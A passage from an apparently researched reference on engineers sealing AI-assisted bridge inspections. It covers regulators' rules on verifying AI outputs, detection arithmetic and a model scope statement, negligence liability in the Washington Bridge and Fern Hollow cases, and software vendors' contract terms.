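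The council's committees have focused more on forged seals. According to NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026), its law enforcement committee planned a webinar on AI but recommended no change to the model rule on sealing, because members first need to settle on better security against fraud. Stronger digital signatures would show that a seal is genuine, but they would not address Gilmore's worry about whether the engineer checked anything.

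| Text | Does it bind? | What it means for a signer |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina's conduct rule | Yes, all licensees in the state | Control the work and be able to prove it |
| North Carolina board's AI guidelines | As guidance on the binding rule | Be able to reproduce the output without AI |
| Texas board's opinion | Advisory, but it rests on binding rules | Review outputs for completeness and accuracy |
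| PEGNL's guideline | Ignoring it can lead to discipline | Test the tool, verify its outputs, disclose its use |
| RICS standard by Pullinger and Rowlands | Yes, RICS members and regulated firms | Put a named surveyor's decision on reliability in writing |
| NCEES position statement | Only if a state adopts it | Check outputs independently before use |
| ASCE's policy statement | Advisory | Keep judgment and responsibility with the engineer |
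| NSPE's position on responsible charge | Advisory | Take part from the start |

### Confirming a flag and confirming an absence

If software flags a crack in a weld, an inspector can check it by cleaning the weld and looking at it. But to be sure that the software missed nothing, someone would have to inspect the whole structure again, and even that person might miss a crack.

In the earlier survey, 50 of the 10,000 image tiles were cracked, and the AI has a 95 percent chance of catching each one. The odds that any single unflagged tile is sound are about 3,900 to 1, but the engineer signs for all of them. If the AI's errors are independent, the chance that it caught all 50 cracked tiles is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent, so an engineer who visited every flag and then signed a report stating "no other cracks" would be wrong about 92 percent of the time. On a bridge with only two cracked tiles,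 the same statement would be right about 90 percent of the time, but the engineer can't know beforehand how many tiles are cracked.

Inspections without AI also miss cracks. An inspector who misses 20 percent of cracks has almost no chance of finding all 50 cracks on a bridge. So an engineer could honestly certify only that qualified people had looked at certain members from a certain distance and reported what they found, not that the bridge had no unreported cracks.

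In routine inspections under the federal bridge standards, the engineer can still vouch for the same work as before, because the team leader must be on site and the team inspects the bridge anyway, with the AI's results as an addition. The difficulty comes when nobody looks at the unflagged images, as might happen in a service inspection, in a survey between required inspections, or in a Florida façade survey where the engineer visits only the balconies that the software picked out. The engineer then has no person's observations of the unflagged parts to vouch for, only the software's past performance.

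### Three readings of the duty to reproduce

North Carolina's board doesn't define "reproducing the output", and the phrase can bear at least three meanings for an AI that detects defects.

The case for banning learned detectors starts from the words "fully understood". A beam calculation done by software has a hand calculation behind it, which an engineer can follow line by line. A detector's score of 0.83 for a patch of steel comes from a very large number of internal values, and no engineer could work it out on paper. The conduct rule also requires full professional knowledge of the work and control over it. The rule requires engineers to be able to answer questions about the decision too, and a strict regulator could add that an engineer can't do so without being able to explain why the software passed over a weld.

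This reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidelines. The board expressly covers AI used as an assistive tool or to produce a final product, and it asks for records of AI tool assessments and validation. Those provisions would have little purpose if licensees could not use models that learn from data. "Output" here most naturally means the list of defects, which a person can produce with a ladder and a flashlight. The reading is more plausible for a tool that reports damage no inspector could find by other means. Even then, an engineer can often check the result another way, such as by drilling into concrete where the software flags a possible hidden void.

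One reading requires a second inspection every time. This is the safer reading, because only another search can find what the software missed, and an engineer who checks only the flags before signing for the whole structure has not done that search. It also fits Evans's statement that work must be reproducible without AI. PEGNL's guideline is similar, in that it requires engineers to verify AI outputs independently, by traditional methods or professional judgment.

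But the North Carolina board wrote "capable of" and "if necessary", which describe an ability and a condition for using it. Those words would be unnecessary if the licensee had to repeat the whole inspection every time. Repeating a large inspection would also be slow. At five seconds a tile, an engineer could search the 10,000 tiles within two working days, but a survey of 2,000 photographs, at the Kompanets study's 63 tiles per photograph, would take about 175 hours, or more than four working weeks. AI would then be useful only as a second reader, and the board could have written that requirement explicitly if it had intended it.

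Two human inspections of the same structure would also give different results, as the spread of ratings in the Federal Highway Administration's 2001 study showed. If reproducing an output required an identical list of defects, reports by human inspectors would fail too.

On the **statistical assurance** reading, the engineer shows that the tool finds a known share of defects in conditions like these, then checks a random sample of the current results. The RICS standard supports this reading best. For automated or high-volume outputs, Pullinger and Rowlands consider it "generally neither necessary nor proportionate" to examine each one. They require random samples at regular intervals, while the firm remains accountable for every output. This approach is also consistent with North Carolina's demand for validation records and PEGNL's requirement to test tools on problems with known answers.

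Random samples work well for common errors, such as a wrong figure in a property description, but missed cracks are so rare among unflagged tiles that a sample of 300 would probably contain none. Blind tests and planted defects are much better evidence, but they measure how often the tool misses cracks in general, and the engineer is signing for one bridge. A test score also only loosely counts as "reproducing the output independently from any AI program".

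The wording best supports a fourth position between the last two, in which the licensee must always be able to inspect without the AI and must do so when there is reason to. The phrase "replicated, and, if necessary, reproduced" suggests two separate steps. An engineer could replicate a result by running the same version of the software on the stored photographs, and reproduce it by sending people to inspect the structure.

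Under this interpretation, a firm would fall short of the duty if it couldn't reproduce the AI's results because it had let its experienced inspectors go and couldn't obtain a lift, or because its vendor deleted the photographs after processing them. The engineer would also have to decide beforehand when reproduction is necessary. It should always be necessary for steel members whose fracture could bring down the bridge, which federal rules already require inspectors to examine hands-on. For less critical members, statistical assurance and a sampled re-inspection seem a reasonable basis for signing, as long as the engineer doesn't claim more in the report than they support. An engineer in North Carolina who intends to rely on this interpretation should ask the board about it in writing, since only a court can overrule the board's reading of its guidelines.

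### Before the engineer signs

Before the survey, the engineer has to do most of the work that justifies signing the report. The engineer writes the scope, chooses the software version and the threshold, and checks whether the test evidence applies to the structure. Tests on painted girders, for example, don't show how well a detector works on weathering steel. The engineer also randomly selects sections to re-inspect and sets a limit on misses, because anyone who sets that limit after seeing the results will be tempted to choose one that the results meet.

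The engineer or a person under the engineer's direction should look at the early photographs on the day of the survey, while the drone is still there to repeat a flight. If a flag suggests that a main member has fractured, the team should report it at once, without waiting for the sign-off.

Dismissed flags need the most careful records, because in each case the AI reported a defect and a person overruled it. "Paint run, seen and felt from 30 cm on October 6, photograph attached" is a better reason than "Shadow" because it gives the next inspector something to compare and shows that someone went to the spot instead of deciding from a screen. If most of the dismissals on a large job have identical wording and were entered seconds apart, the engineer should have a second person judge a sample.

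| Part of the inspection file | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Scope | Members, distances and dates, and any legal requirement the survey is meant to satisfy |
| Software | Product, version and threshold, and who chose them |
| Test evidence | Kinds and sizes of defects, number found and missed, who ran the test, and how many times the vendor took it |
| Coverage | Original photographs, and a list of surfaces the camera missed or could not see clearly |
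| Flags | Who judged each one, whether on site or on screen, and the reason for every dismissal |
| Checks for misses | Results of re-inspection and planted defects, with the limits set beforehand |
| Supervision | Dated instructions from the engineer, changes ordered and work rejected |
| Reliability decision | The engineer's written concerns and conclusion about whether the results are fit for this use |

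Supervision records are the easiest to forget because they are ordinary emails and marked-up plans, which people rarely think of as evidence. They may matter more than the software's test score for proving that the engineer was in responsible charge.

Under North Carolina's rule, two or more professionals may certify the same work if each notes under the seal the subject for which they are responsible. One could take responsibility for the AI survey and its validation, and another for what the defects mean for the structure, but each would need responsible charge of their own part. NSPE proposes that anyone who designs, deploys or oversees AI with a direct impact on public safety meet the same standards as licensed engineers. That would include the people who build the software, but for now an engineer can't assume that a licensed person is responsible for the model.

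### A model statement of scope

North Carolina's conduct rule requires licensees to be truthful in their reports and to include all relevant information. A statement of scope is a good way to do so. The following example, with an invented bridge and invented figures, is for an extra survey that no rule requires:

> The engineer whose seal appears below directed this survey of the painted steel girders in spans 1 to 4 on October 5 and 6, 2026. A drone photographed the girders from no more than 3 meters away, and detection software, version 4.2, searched the photographs for cracks at a threshold of 0.3. In a blind test on painted steel at the same distance and threshold, this version found 45 of 46 cracks longer than 90 mm, which supports a detection rate of at least 90 percent for such cracks, with 95 percent confidence. The software flagged 212 places. Inspectors examined each one within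 arm's length, confirmed 9 cracks and dismissed the other 203 flags for the reasons recorded in the file. A second team, which had not seen the flags, inspected all of span 2 within arm's length and found 4 cracks, all of which the software had flagged. In the other spans, nobody searched the areas that the software did not flag. The survey did not cover the bearings, the upper faces of the bottom flanges, or the east girder of span 3, which was too dirty to assess. Cracks may remain in these areas, and shorter cracks may remain anywhere. This report is not a finding that the girders have no other cracks, and the survey does not replace the routine inspection due in June 2027.

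An owner is most likely to want to remove the sentence about areas that nobody searched, but it is the most important one to keep. Without it, a reader could assume that a person had looked at the whole bridge. The result from span 2 is reassuring but weak, since finding 4 out of 4 cracks supports only the claim that the software detects at least 47 percent of them. It still belongs in the statement because the team might have found a crack that the software had missed.

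A statement like this describes the work but does not excuse poor work. The boards hold licensees responsible for everything under their seal, however much of it came from AI. How far such wording limits a claim for damages is a separate question. An engineer also can't use the statement to omit anything the law requires. In the report of a required hands-on inspection, the same list of areas not covered would show that the inspection was incomplete.

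### When to refuse

An engineer should not sign if any of these is true:

- The engineer became involved only after the survey and the analysis were finished.
- The vendor changed the software after the test, or tested it on a different kind of structure.
- Nobody has examined a serious flag on site.
- The re-inspection found more misses than the limit set beforehand, and nobody has worked out which other areas might be affected.
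- The firm could not carry out the inspection without the software.
- The owner wants the report to state that there are no other defects, or to omit the areas that the survey did not cover.

Some of these problems are easy to fix. A team can recheck a flag, and an owner may accept a narrower statement once the engineer explains the arithmetic. Late involvement is harder to fix, because under NSPE's definition reviewing the work afterwards is not responsible charge, however thorough the review. The engineer would have to take over the work, which could mean setting a new scope, checking the coverage of the original photographs, rerunning the software at a chosen threshold and sending inspectors to the bridge. If the photographs are good, this may cost much less than a new flight.

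An owner may still overrule the engineer and rely on the unsigned report. If overruling the engineer's professional judgment endangers the public, North Carolina's rule requires the engineer to notify the employer or client, any other affected parties and the regulatory agencies of the possible consequences.

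## Working out who is liable for a missed or ignored defect

When a structure fails or has to close, people search the old inspection reports for whoever missed or ignored the defect. A licensing board and a court may both examine the same report. The board decides whether the engineer broke the profession's rules, and it can restrict or revoke a license even if the structure is sound and nobody has lost anything. In a damages claim, the court decides whether someone's fault caused a loss and how much that person owes. An engineer who seals a report without responsible charge can therefore lose a license without owing damages, and a firm can pay a large settlement without any board opening a case.

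### The steps of a negligence claim

Judge Brian Stern (2025), in *Decision*, listed the four elements of negligence when he ruled on Rhode Island's suit over the Washington Bridge. The claimant must prove a legal duty, a breach of it, a causal link between the breach and the harm, and an actual loss.

An engineer who agrees to inspect a bridge owes a duty of reasonable care to the client and usually to people who would be hurt if the bridge fell. The agreed scope of work limits that duty. Steere Engineering, one of the firms Rhode Island sued, argued that its subcontract covered only spans 15 to 18 and not the piers where the steel broke. Judge Stern declined to consider the subcontract so early in the case, partly because the state had not yet been able to find out whether it was the only one.

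An engineer who misses a defect breaches the duty only if the inspection fell below the standard of care, and claimants usually need expert witnesses to prove that it did. The Purdue inspectors, working on painted steel at arm's length, had a 50% chance of finding a 26 mm crack, so an inspector who missed one of that size may have been as careful as most. An inspector who walked past a snapped rod in plain view would have a much weaker defense.

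Proving that a missed defect caused a loss is harder than it looks. The claimant has to show that a competent inspector would have reported the defect, that the owner would have acted on the report, and that the action would have prevented the loss. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chances of these are 80, 70 and 80 percent. The chance of all three is then about 45 percent, which falls short of the "more likely than not" standard in civil courts, even though each is likely on its own. Juries don't normally multiply like this. But a defendant who can show that the owner would have done nothing has disproved causation, however poor the inspection was.

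The loss must also be one that negligence law covers. That includes injuries and damage to other property, but often not the cost of replacing the inspected structure. Whether that cost was covered became the main legal dispute in Rhode Island.

### Who can be sued

In most US states engineers are personally liable for their own professional negligence, even as employees. Their employer is liable too, and claimants usually pursue the firm because it has more money and more insurance. Rhode Island sued 13 companies and no individual engineers. (Claims against a company that makes inspection software depend heavily on its contracts, and they raise problems of their own.)

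An owner who neglects repairs can be liable to people whom the structure injures. When the owner sues, its neglect counts against its own claim. Rhode Island uses comparative negligence, under which the court reduces the damages by the claimant's share of the fault. For example, using invented figures, if a jury put the loss at $400 million and the state's share of the fault at 40 percent, the state would recover $240 million on its negligence claim.

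Public owners have protection that private ones lack. State laws determine when people can sue a state or city for negligence, and many limit the damages. Pennsylvania caps the total that everyone injured in one accident can recover from a city at $500,000, so badly injured people there have a strong reason to look for a private firm that was also at fault.

### The Washington Bridge and the defects nobody reported in time

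The westbound Washington Bridge carried Interstate 195 over the Seekonk River into Providence. It opened in 1968 and handled 96,000 vehicles a day. It may have been the only bridge of its design in the country.

Parts of the bridge worked like a seesaw. A concrete beam rested on a pier, with another beam weighing down one end and steel tie-down rods holding the other end in place. Tightly stretched steel cables inside the concrete beams kept them from cracking under traffic. Grout around the cables protected them from water and salt.

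On December 8, 2023, engineers from VHB, the lead designer on a repair project for the I-195 Washington Bridge, identified broken rods at one pier and compromised rods at another. The state closed the bridge three days later. Investigators then found gaps in the grout and corrosion so widespread that the state decided to demolish the bridge. The state has since awarded a $427 million contract to rebuild it, according to *Contractors File Counterclaim in Suit Over Emergency Closure of I-195 Washington Bridge* (Thorpe, 2025).

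Nine inspections since 2016 had not led anyone to close it. The dates in this table come from the State of Rhode Island's *Amended Complaint* (2025).

| Year | Firm | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | TranSystems | Special |
| 2017 | Collins Engineers | Routine |
| 2017 | AECOM | Special, limited to certain beam ends |
| 2018 | Michael Baker International | Special |
| 2019 | AECOM | Routine and special |
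| 2020 | AECOM | Special |
| 2021 | Jacobs Engineering | Routine, special and underwater |
| 2022 | TranSystems | Special |
| 2023 | AECOM | Routine |

The state alleges that all five firms failed to recognize or address elements critical to the bridge's safety. AECOM finished the last inspection in July 2023, less than five months before VHB found the broken rods. The state also sued AECOM over its earlier repair designs for the bridge, and it sued Barletta and Aetna, the joint-venture contractors on the later project.

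An inspector could have seen only four of the two piers' 24 rods. *Forensic Evaluation and Procedural Audit Related to PT Tie-Down Failures* (2024), by the state's consultants Wiss, Janney, Elstner Associates, shows that concrete hid all but those at the outer corners. The two broken rods that the consultants saw in December 2023 were at outer corners, and corrosion had thinned the steel around the breaks. A careful inspector, or a drone with a good camera, might therefore have noticed the corrosion on those two, but neither could have seen the 20 hidden rods or the cables inside the beams.

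Much depends on when the rods broke. If they broke in the fall of 2023, no earlier inspector could have reported a fracture, and the state would have to argue that the firms should have reported the corrosion or warned that most of the rods were out of sight. The second argument doesn't depend on when the rods broke. The duty to give such a warning would resemble an engineer's duty to list the surfaces that a survey did not cover.

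A proposal the joint venture made in 2021 may weaken its defence. It offered to replace a tie-down it called "fracture-critical" at a third pier with a column, so that the state would no longer have to inspect that part every year. The state points out that the contractors understood how dangerous a broken tie-down would be and did nothing about the rods at the two piers where they later failed. The contractors answer that the state's instructions to bidders ruled out work on the rods.

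### The economic loss rule

The defendants first relied on the economic loss rule, which applies regardless of the quality of the inspections. Under the rule, someone who has suffered only a financial loss can't recover it in negligence and has to rely on a contract. The rule exists because businesses can bargain over risk in advance, and courts don't want negligence law to upset the bargain. If a defective part ruins only the thing it belongs to, the repair bill is an economic loss. Nobody was hurt at the Washington Bridge, and the firms argued that the state was simply claiming the price of a new bridge.

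The rule matters most for firms with no contract with the owner. Several defendants were subconsultants hired by AECOM or named in the joint venture's proposal, and the state sued them only for negligence and on related theories. In Rhode Island, the rule applies even when the parties have no direct contract. A subcontractor that analyzed drone photographs would be in much the same position.

In February 2025 Stern refused to make an exception for the state because, in his view, it had acted as a sophisticated business with as much bargaining power as the engineering firms. He also refused an exception for dangerous conditions, which a Maryland court had allowed for homeowners with defective roofs. But the state had alleged damage to its property without saying which property, so he let it amend the complaint.

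The state then revised its complaint to cite the adjacent eastbound bridge, which was built between 1928 and 1930 and has carried traffic in both directions since the closure. The state alleged that the extra traffic was wearing out this bridge, that repairs had become much more frequent, and that the state had needed to install sensors to monitor the structure. Four firms asked the judge to dismiss the revised complaint.

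The defendants' best argument was that the damage to the other bridge was only the cost of using a substitute. A Kansas federal court had treated the cost of hiring a replacement for an aircraft that couldn't fly as economic loss. Steere argued that almost any owner could otherwise escape the economic loss rule by pointing to wear on whatever it used instead. Stern (2025), in a second *Decision*, answered that the state had alleged real physical harm, well beyond ordinary wear, to a bridge never meant to carry traffic in both directions. He also declined to treat the two bridges as one system, since the state alleged that they were independent structures, and he let the negligence claims proceed.

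This is a strange basis for a claim of hundreds of millions of dollars. If the state had had no second bridge to wear out, its negligence claims might have been dismissed. The ruling also doesn't settle how much the state can recover, because at this stage the judge had to assume that everything in the complaint was true. At trial the state will have to prove the wear, and Jacobs has already objected that the two bridges together might have suffered just as much wear if both had stayed open. Ocean State Media's *Judge Denies Latest Attempt by Washington Bridge Contractors to Toss State's Lawsuit* noted that the claim also seemed to contradict officials' assurances that the eastbound bridge was safe for two-way traffic.

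The contract claims avoid the economic loss rule, but the state had not identified any contract term that the firms broke. Stern called this a "close call" and let the claims continue because every contract in Rhode Island carries an implied promise of good faith, and the firms may have broken at least that promise.

The defendants also argued that an inspector's failure to notice a worn-out part that needed repair anyway does not entitle the state to a new bridge. This is a good point, because an inspector who misses corrosion doesn't cause it, and the owner would have had to pay for some repairs anyway. Stern identified two losses that an inadequate inspection could still cause. The state may have lost the chance to repair the bridge while that was possible, or it may have spent money repairing a bridge that was already beyond saving. Proving either loss requires evidence of the cables'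 condition in a particular year, which is one reason AECOM has been arranging to test pieces of the bridge that the state preserved.

### What the owner knew

The firms' other main defense rests on the state's own history with the bridge. In January 1992 the engineering firm A.G. Lichtenstein & Associates reported that the cables had corrosion and that shadows on radiographs (images made by passing radiation through the concrete) suggested gaps in the grout. Repairs between 1996 and 1998 confirmed the gaps, and workers added grout.

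Barletta and Aetna filed a counterclaim in June 2025, alleging that the 1992 report also called for more advanced radiographic testing before any rehabilitation, and that the state did this testing only after the closure. According to Ocean State Media's *Contractors Say State Hid Decades-Old Warnings About Washington Bridge Defects*, they also allege that the state never gave the report to the firms bidding on the repair project.

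If they are right, the state would have been careless with its own bridge, which would reduce its damages in negligence, and it would have withheld information from the people it now blames. But the 1992 advice does not clear the inspecting firms of liability. The state hired them to find out what was wrong, and the 2013 request for proposals that AECOM answered required the consultant to review the existing inspection reports. A court may well decide that a consultant who knew about past grout repairs should have recommended tests too. It also isn't clear what testing in 1992 would have shown, since the cables had another three decades to corrode.

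More recent decisions may be harder for the state to explain. In 2019 the state transportation department was ending Cardi's repair contract early, after lane closures had caused long traffic jams. Cardi asked whether it should add waterproofing or drains, and offered to wrap some beams in reinforcing fiber. Hummel's *No Thank You*, which draws on emails between Cardi and the department, reports that the department said no nearly a dozen times. It also reports that water had poured through the bridge onto the support rods for at least five years.

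According to Rhode Island PBS's *Forensic analysis of the Washington Bridge failure*, the state's own consultants also found in an audit that officials should have been aware of the problems, although they did not settle on a single cause. The state had a draft of the audit in April 2024, four months before it sued. The defendants did not obtain it until September 2025, by subpoena, after they had argued their motions to dismiss.

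### The case in late 2026

Twelve defendants remain in Rhode Island's Washington Bridge lawsuit after the state dropped Commonwealth Engineers without prejudice, meaning it could sue the firm again. The attorney general's office said that documents from the other defendants highlighted those defendants' central role, according to 94HJY's *Rhode Island To Drop Lawsuit Against One Washington Bridge Defendant* (2026). The Rhode Island Superior Court's *Order* (2026) of July 30 records that the other defendants had agreed to the dismissal.

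Commonwealth had said from the start that the state had sued the wrong firm. In 2024 it filed a motion to dismiss with the Rhode Island Superior Court's *Omnibus Calendar Assignment Form*, and attached the reports of the two inspections it was supposed to have assisted. Those reports named only AECOM. The 2023 report on the eastbound bridge named both firms, which may have caused the confusion. It took Commonwealth almost two years to get out of the case, and a record of who inspected which member might have shortened that.

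By June 2026 the state had handed over 921,821 pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Status Report* (2026), and AECOM complained that about 84 percent of them had arrived in April and May. The Rhode Island Superior Court's later *Order* (2026) extended the deadline for gathering facts to November 2, with the first expert reports due on December 2 and work on expert evidence running until May 15, 2027. As of August 2025 the court planned to start the trial in November 2027 and expected it to last six to eight weeks. No court has yet decided whether any of the inspections fell below the standard of care.

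### Fern Hollow and the defects everyone had read about

Pittsburgh's Fern Hollow Bridge collapsed on January 28, 2022, with a city bus and several cars on it. People were injured, but nobody died. Inspectors had rated the bridge poor since 2011 and had repeatedly recommended maintenance that the city, which owned it, did not carry out.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported on the collapse in 2024. A steel plate that tied together parts of one of the bridge's legs had corroded until it failed. Water and debris had collected around the legs, which kept the weathering steel from drying out and forming its protective coat. The NTSB concluded that the corrosion went so far because the city failed to act on repeated recommendations.

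The NTSB also blamed poor-quality inspections and a failure to identify all the members whose fracture could bring down the bridge. The calculations of how much weight the bridge could carry were wrong too, and correct ones would have required closing it. The agency said Pennsylvania's transportation department had supervised the city's inspection program too loosely.

A firm sued over a bridge like this will say that it reported the corrosion and the owner ignored it. That defense is strong if the report was accurate but weaker if it understated the damage, because an owner who puts off a recommendation to clean the drains might not put off an order to close the road. The claimant would have to show that a competent inspector would have measured the remaining steel, that the engineer would then have calculated a much lower capacity, and that the law would have required the city to close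 the bridge. The last point is easier to prove because a federal rule requires owners to close any bridge that cannot carry three tons.

People injured in the collapse have brought claims against the city and against firms that inspected the bridge. The economic loss rule does not block these claims, because the claimants were physically hurt. But federal law bars the use of the NTSB's report as evidence in a damages suit, so their own experts have to establish what a competent inspector would have found.

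Better detection software would have helped little, because the city was leaving known defects unrepaired. It might even have made things worse by adding hundreds of minor flags to a list nobody was working through. Software that measured the thickness of the remaining steel would have been more useful, because wrong numbers allowed the bridge to stay open.

### Hernando de Soto and the crack in the old video

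On May 11, 2021, inspectors on the Hernando de Soto Bridge, which carries Interstate 40 over the Mississippi at Memphis, found a fracture in one of its main steel girders. They called 911 to get traffic stopped, and the bridge stayed closed for nearly three months. The Arkansas Department of Transportation, which was responsible for inspecting the bridge, announced that drone video from May 2019 showed the damage. The department dismissed an employee who had inspected the bridge in 2019 and 2020 without reporting the crack.

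Without the video, the employee could have said that the crack was new. An inspection that leaves only a written report gives a court little evidence, because an inspector could write "no cracks observed" after searching for an hour or without looking at all. A stored photograph can show that a crack existed by a certain date and roughly how long it was. It can also clear an inspector if it is sharp and shows sound steel at the same weld.

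Images create a risk of hindsight bias, because a crack is easy to see once you know where it is. The original inspector may have had thousands of pictures to get through, or may never have received the video. For a fair test, the court's experts could mix the disputed picture into a large batch from the same survey and give the batch to inspectors who know nothing about the case. If 27 out of 30 spot the crack, the original inspector probably fell below the standard of care, but if only three do, it would be hard to call the miss careless.

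An AI inspection leaves a much fuller record than a human one, including the score for each region and the time each reviewer spent on each flag, all of which could become evidence. Investigators can also rerun the frozen version of the software on the old photographs to see what it would have flagged at another setting, which they can't do with a human inspector. But results from newer software prove little about fault, because the standard of care is that of the time of the inspection. A model released in 2030 may find cracks in photographs from 2026 that no reasonable person would have found.

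Firms would be wrong to delete their inspection images. If a firm destroys evidence when it can see a lawsuit coming, the court may tell the jury to assume the evidence was unfavorable to the firm. The firm would also lose images that might clear it.

### When the AI missed the defect and the engineer relied on it

AI was not the deciding issue in any of these three cases. No court appears to have decided a claim over a structural defect that AI missed, or one that it flagged and a person dismissed. The rest of this analysis therefore applies the ordinary rules of negligence to both situations.

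An engineer who relies on software still owes the competent inspection they promised, so their liability for a missed defect depends on whether that reliance was reasonable. An engineer who used a tested version of the software on the kind of steel it was tested on, had a sample re-inspected, and told the owner which areas nobody had searched has a good defense, even if the inspection missed a crack. There is almost no defense for letting software replace a legally required hands-on inspection, because courts commonly treat breaking a safety rule as evidence of negligence, and in some states as negligence in itself.

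A careless engineer may escape liability on causation. Suppose an engineer wrongly skipped the hands-on inspection of a beam with a 20 mm crack, and the crack later grew and broke the beam. On the detection curve for the Purdue inspectors, a hands-on inspection would have found a crack of that length about 42 percent of the time. A proper inspection would therefore probably have missed it too, and the claim fails on the usual more-likely-than-not test. At 100 mm the figure is about 86 percent, so the claim succeeds, as it would for any crack longer than the length inspectors find half the time.

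Each additional skipped inspection raises the chance that at least one would have found the crack. If the engineer skipped two inspections and the crack was 20 mm long at both, that chance is 1 − 0.58², or 66 percent, assuming the two are independent. Some courts let patients recover damages for a lost chance of a better outcome. Applying that rule here would avoid the all-or-nothing result, but courts have mostly limited it to medical cases.

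If the engineer's mistake was in the settings, causation is easier to establish. Suppose the engineer raised the threshold from 0.2 to 0.9 to shorten the list of flags. An expert can run the same version of the software on the stored photographs at 0.2 and see whether it flags the crack. If it does, the claimant has proved much of causation but still has to show that the reviewer would have accepted the flag.

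### When the AI flagged the defect and the engineer dismissed it

A claimant's case is strongest when a timestamped record shows that the software marked the exact spot where a beam later broke and that a named person decided the mark was harmless. The two sides then don't have to argue about whether the crack was visible.

Even so, dismissing a correct flag is not automatically negligent. In the survey used earlier, only about 19 percent of flags marked a real crack, so a reviewer has to dismiss about four plausible flags for every real one. A jury that sees only the flag for the crack that led to the failure will get a misleading picture, so the defense should show the jury every flag the reviewer had to judge.

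A formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 helps to separate reasonable dismissals from careless ones. A person is negligent for skipping a precaution if its cost is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, or

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that sending someone to look at a flagged weld costs $2,000, that an overlooked crack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a failure, and that a failure would cost $100 million. With 19 percent of flags real, skipping the visit carries an expected loss of 0.19 × 0.001 × $100 million, or $19,000, so the engineer should send someone. At the low threshold in the first table of this reference, where only about 3 percent of flags are real, the expected loss is still $3,100. The visit costs more than the expected loss only when fewer than 2 percent of flags are real. Courts use the formula as a way of thinking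 and rarely calculate with it. A close-up photograph may also settle many flags without a visit. But for a main member of a large bridge, dismissing a flag based on a blurred image will usually be hard to defend.

A flag that nobody opened is even worse for the firm, because it had the warning and can't claim to have used its judgment.

Causation also depends on whether the owner would have repaired the crack if the engineer had reported it. An owner with Pittsburgh's record would have trouble showing that it would have, and that could defeat its claim against the engineer. The owner's record would help the engineer less against an injured driver, who can sue both and argue that the fault of both contributed to the injury.

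Because of records like these, firms may want to raise the threshold so that there are fewer flags that could be used against them. That would not protect them for long, because the software may also store the scores of unflagged regions. If a missed crack scored 0.48 under a threshold of 0.5, investigators would look at who chose 0.5 and the reasons they recorded. A firm is better off with a threshold it can justify and enough staff to review the flagged regions.

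### When a proven tool was available and nobody used it

At present, an engineer would very probably not be negligent for inspecting a bridge without AI. Few competent engineers use AI to search for cracks, FHWA treats it as a supplement at most, and the published detectors for bridge steel still raise many false alarms.

Following custom is not a complete defense, though. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather forecasts, although most of the industry had not adopted them either. The radios were cheap and reliable. Courts are usually slower to overrule the customs of a profession than those of a trade, but the argument for using a detector would become strong if it had passed a blind test on the same kind of girder, cost little to run and could search photographs the firm had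 already taken. An engineer who had the photographs and a license for the detector but did not run it would be in a worse position than one who had neither.

The claimant would still have to prove that the tool would have found this particular defect. On the Washington Bridge, a crack detector working from photographs could have checked the four exposed rods but not the cables inside the grout. Radiography might have found the gaps in the grout, and the contractors say that an engineer had recommended it for that bridge. A specific recommendation is far better evidence than a product being on the market, because it shows that someone competent thought the test worth doing there and told the owner.

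An engineer who thinks a survey needs another tool should recommend it in writing, stating what defect it might find and what it would cost. If the owner refuses, the engineer still has to do the agreed work properly and tell the owner what that work can't detect. But the owner has then chosen to go without the tool, and bears much of the blame if the defect named in the recommendation brings the structure down.

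## Sharing the risk with software vendors and insurers

If a firm has to pay for a missed crack, the likeliest contributors are the company that sold the detection software and the firm's own insurer. How much they pay depends mostly on documents the firm accepted before the inspection. The engineer is still responsible for the work, as software vendors, insurers and regulators strongly agreed in interviews described in HPAC's *ACEC Research* (2026).

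### What software vendors promise

Jacobs' *Dragonfly Usage Agreement* (2025) is an example of the terms a customer may accept with one click. Jacobs, one of the firms Rhode Island sued over the Washington Bridge, analyzes inspection images that customers supply and charges by the linear foot. The agreement doesn't mention AI, but its clauses would work the same way for software that learns from data.

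Jacobs warrants that its results will be as accurate as the customer's data, but no more accurate than the camera or its operator. It does not promise to find any particular share of defects. If the results are wrong, the customer's only remedy is that Jacobs will make reasonable efforts to produce them again, which is little help once a beam has broken. The customer also agrees that it has not relied on any promise outside the agreement, so it probably cannot hold Jacobs to a detection rate in a sales brochure.

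The customer is responsible for "adequate, independent procedures" to verify that the results are reliable and complete. Checking completeness would mean searching the unflagged areas. CivicPlus' *CodeComply* terms, which cover an AI tool that reviews construction plans, likewise make the results informational only and no substitute for professional engineering. Such a disclaimer is fair for a tool used as a second reader, but harder to accept for one that filters what engineers inspect, because filtering saves money only if people rely on it to skip the unflagged areas.

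Jacobs limits its total liability to what the customer paid in the 12 months before the first claim accrued. If a firm had canceled the service two years earlier, the limit might be zero, depending on how a court dated the claim.

The indemnity clause is less predictable. If one side's breach of the agreement leads to a third-party claim, that side must cover the other's losses, and the cap doesn't apply. A firm sued by an injured driver could argue that Jacobs had breached its accuracy warranty and owed the full amount. Jacobs would reply that redoing the analysis is the only remedy for that breach. If the firm had no procedure for verifying the results, Jacobs might even argue that the firm was in breach and had to cover Jacobs' losses without limit.

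AssetIntel's *End-User Platform Terms* (2025) for its bridge inspection software cap the company's liability to an individual user at $100, but a separate agreement with the user's employer takes precedence. AssetIntel can update its mobile apps automatically. Jacobs can change its service at any time and promises an email if the change is material. An engineer who doesn't notice an update could rely on a blind test of an older version.

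### Terms worth asking for

A warranty that software finds at least 90 percent of long cracks allows for one miss in ten, so a single missed crack does not breach it. The firm would have to show that the true detection rate is below 90 percent. In a fresh test of 46 cracks, software that exactly met the warranty would miss between four and five on average, and it would miss nine or more about 4 percent of the time, so the firm would need about nine misses to make a convincing case.

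A simpler approach is to write a blind test into the contract between the inspection firm and the software vendor. The vendor promises that a named version of its software will miss no more than an agreed number of cracks in a test run by a third party, and pays to re-inspect the affected structures if that version misses more. The firm then has a remedy before a structure fails, and the vendor can estimate the cost of re-inspection in advance.

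| Subject | Term that favors the vendor | Term that protects the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | No promised rate | An agreed blind test, with re-inspection at the vendor's expense if the software fails |
| Liability cap | The last 12 months' fees | The limit of the vendor's insurance, with proof of the policy |
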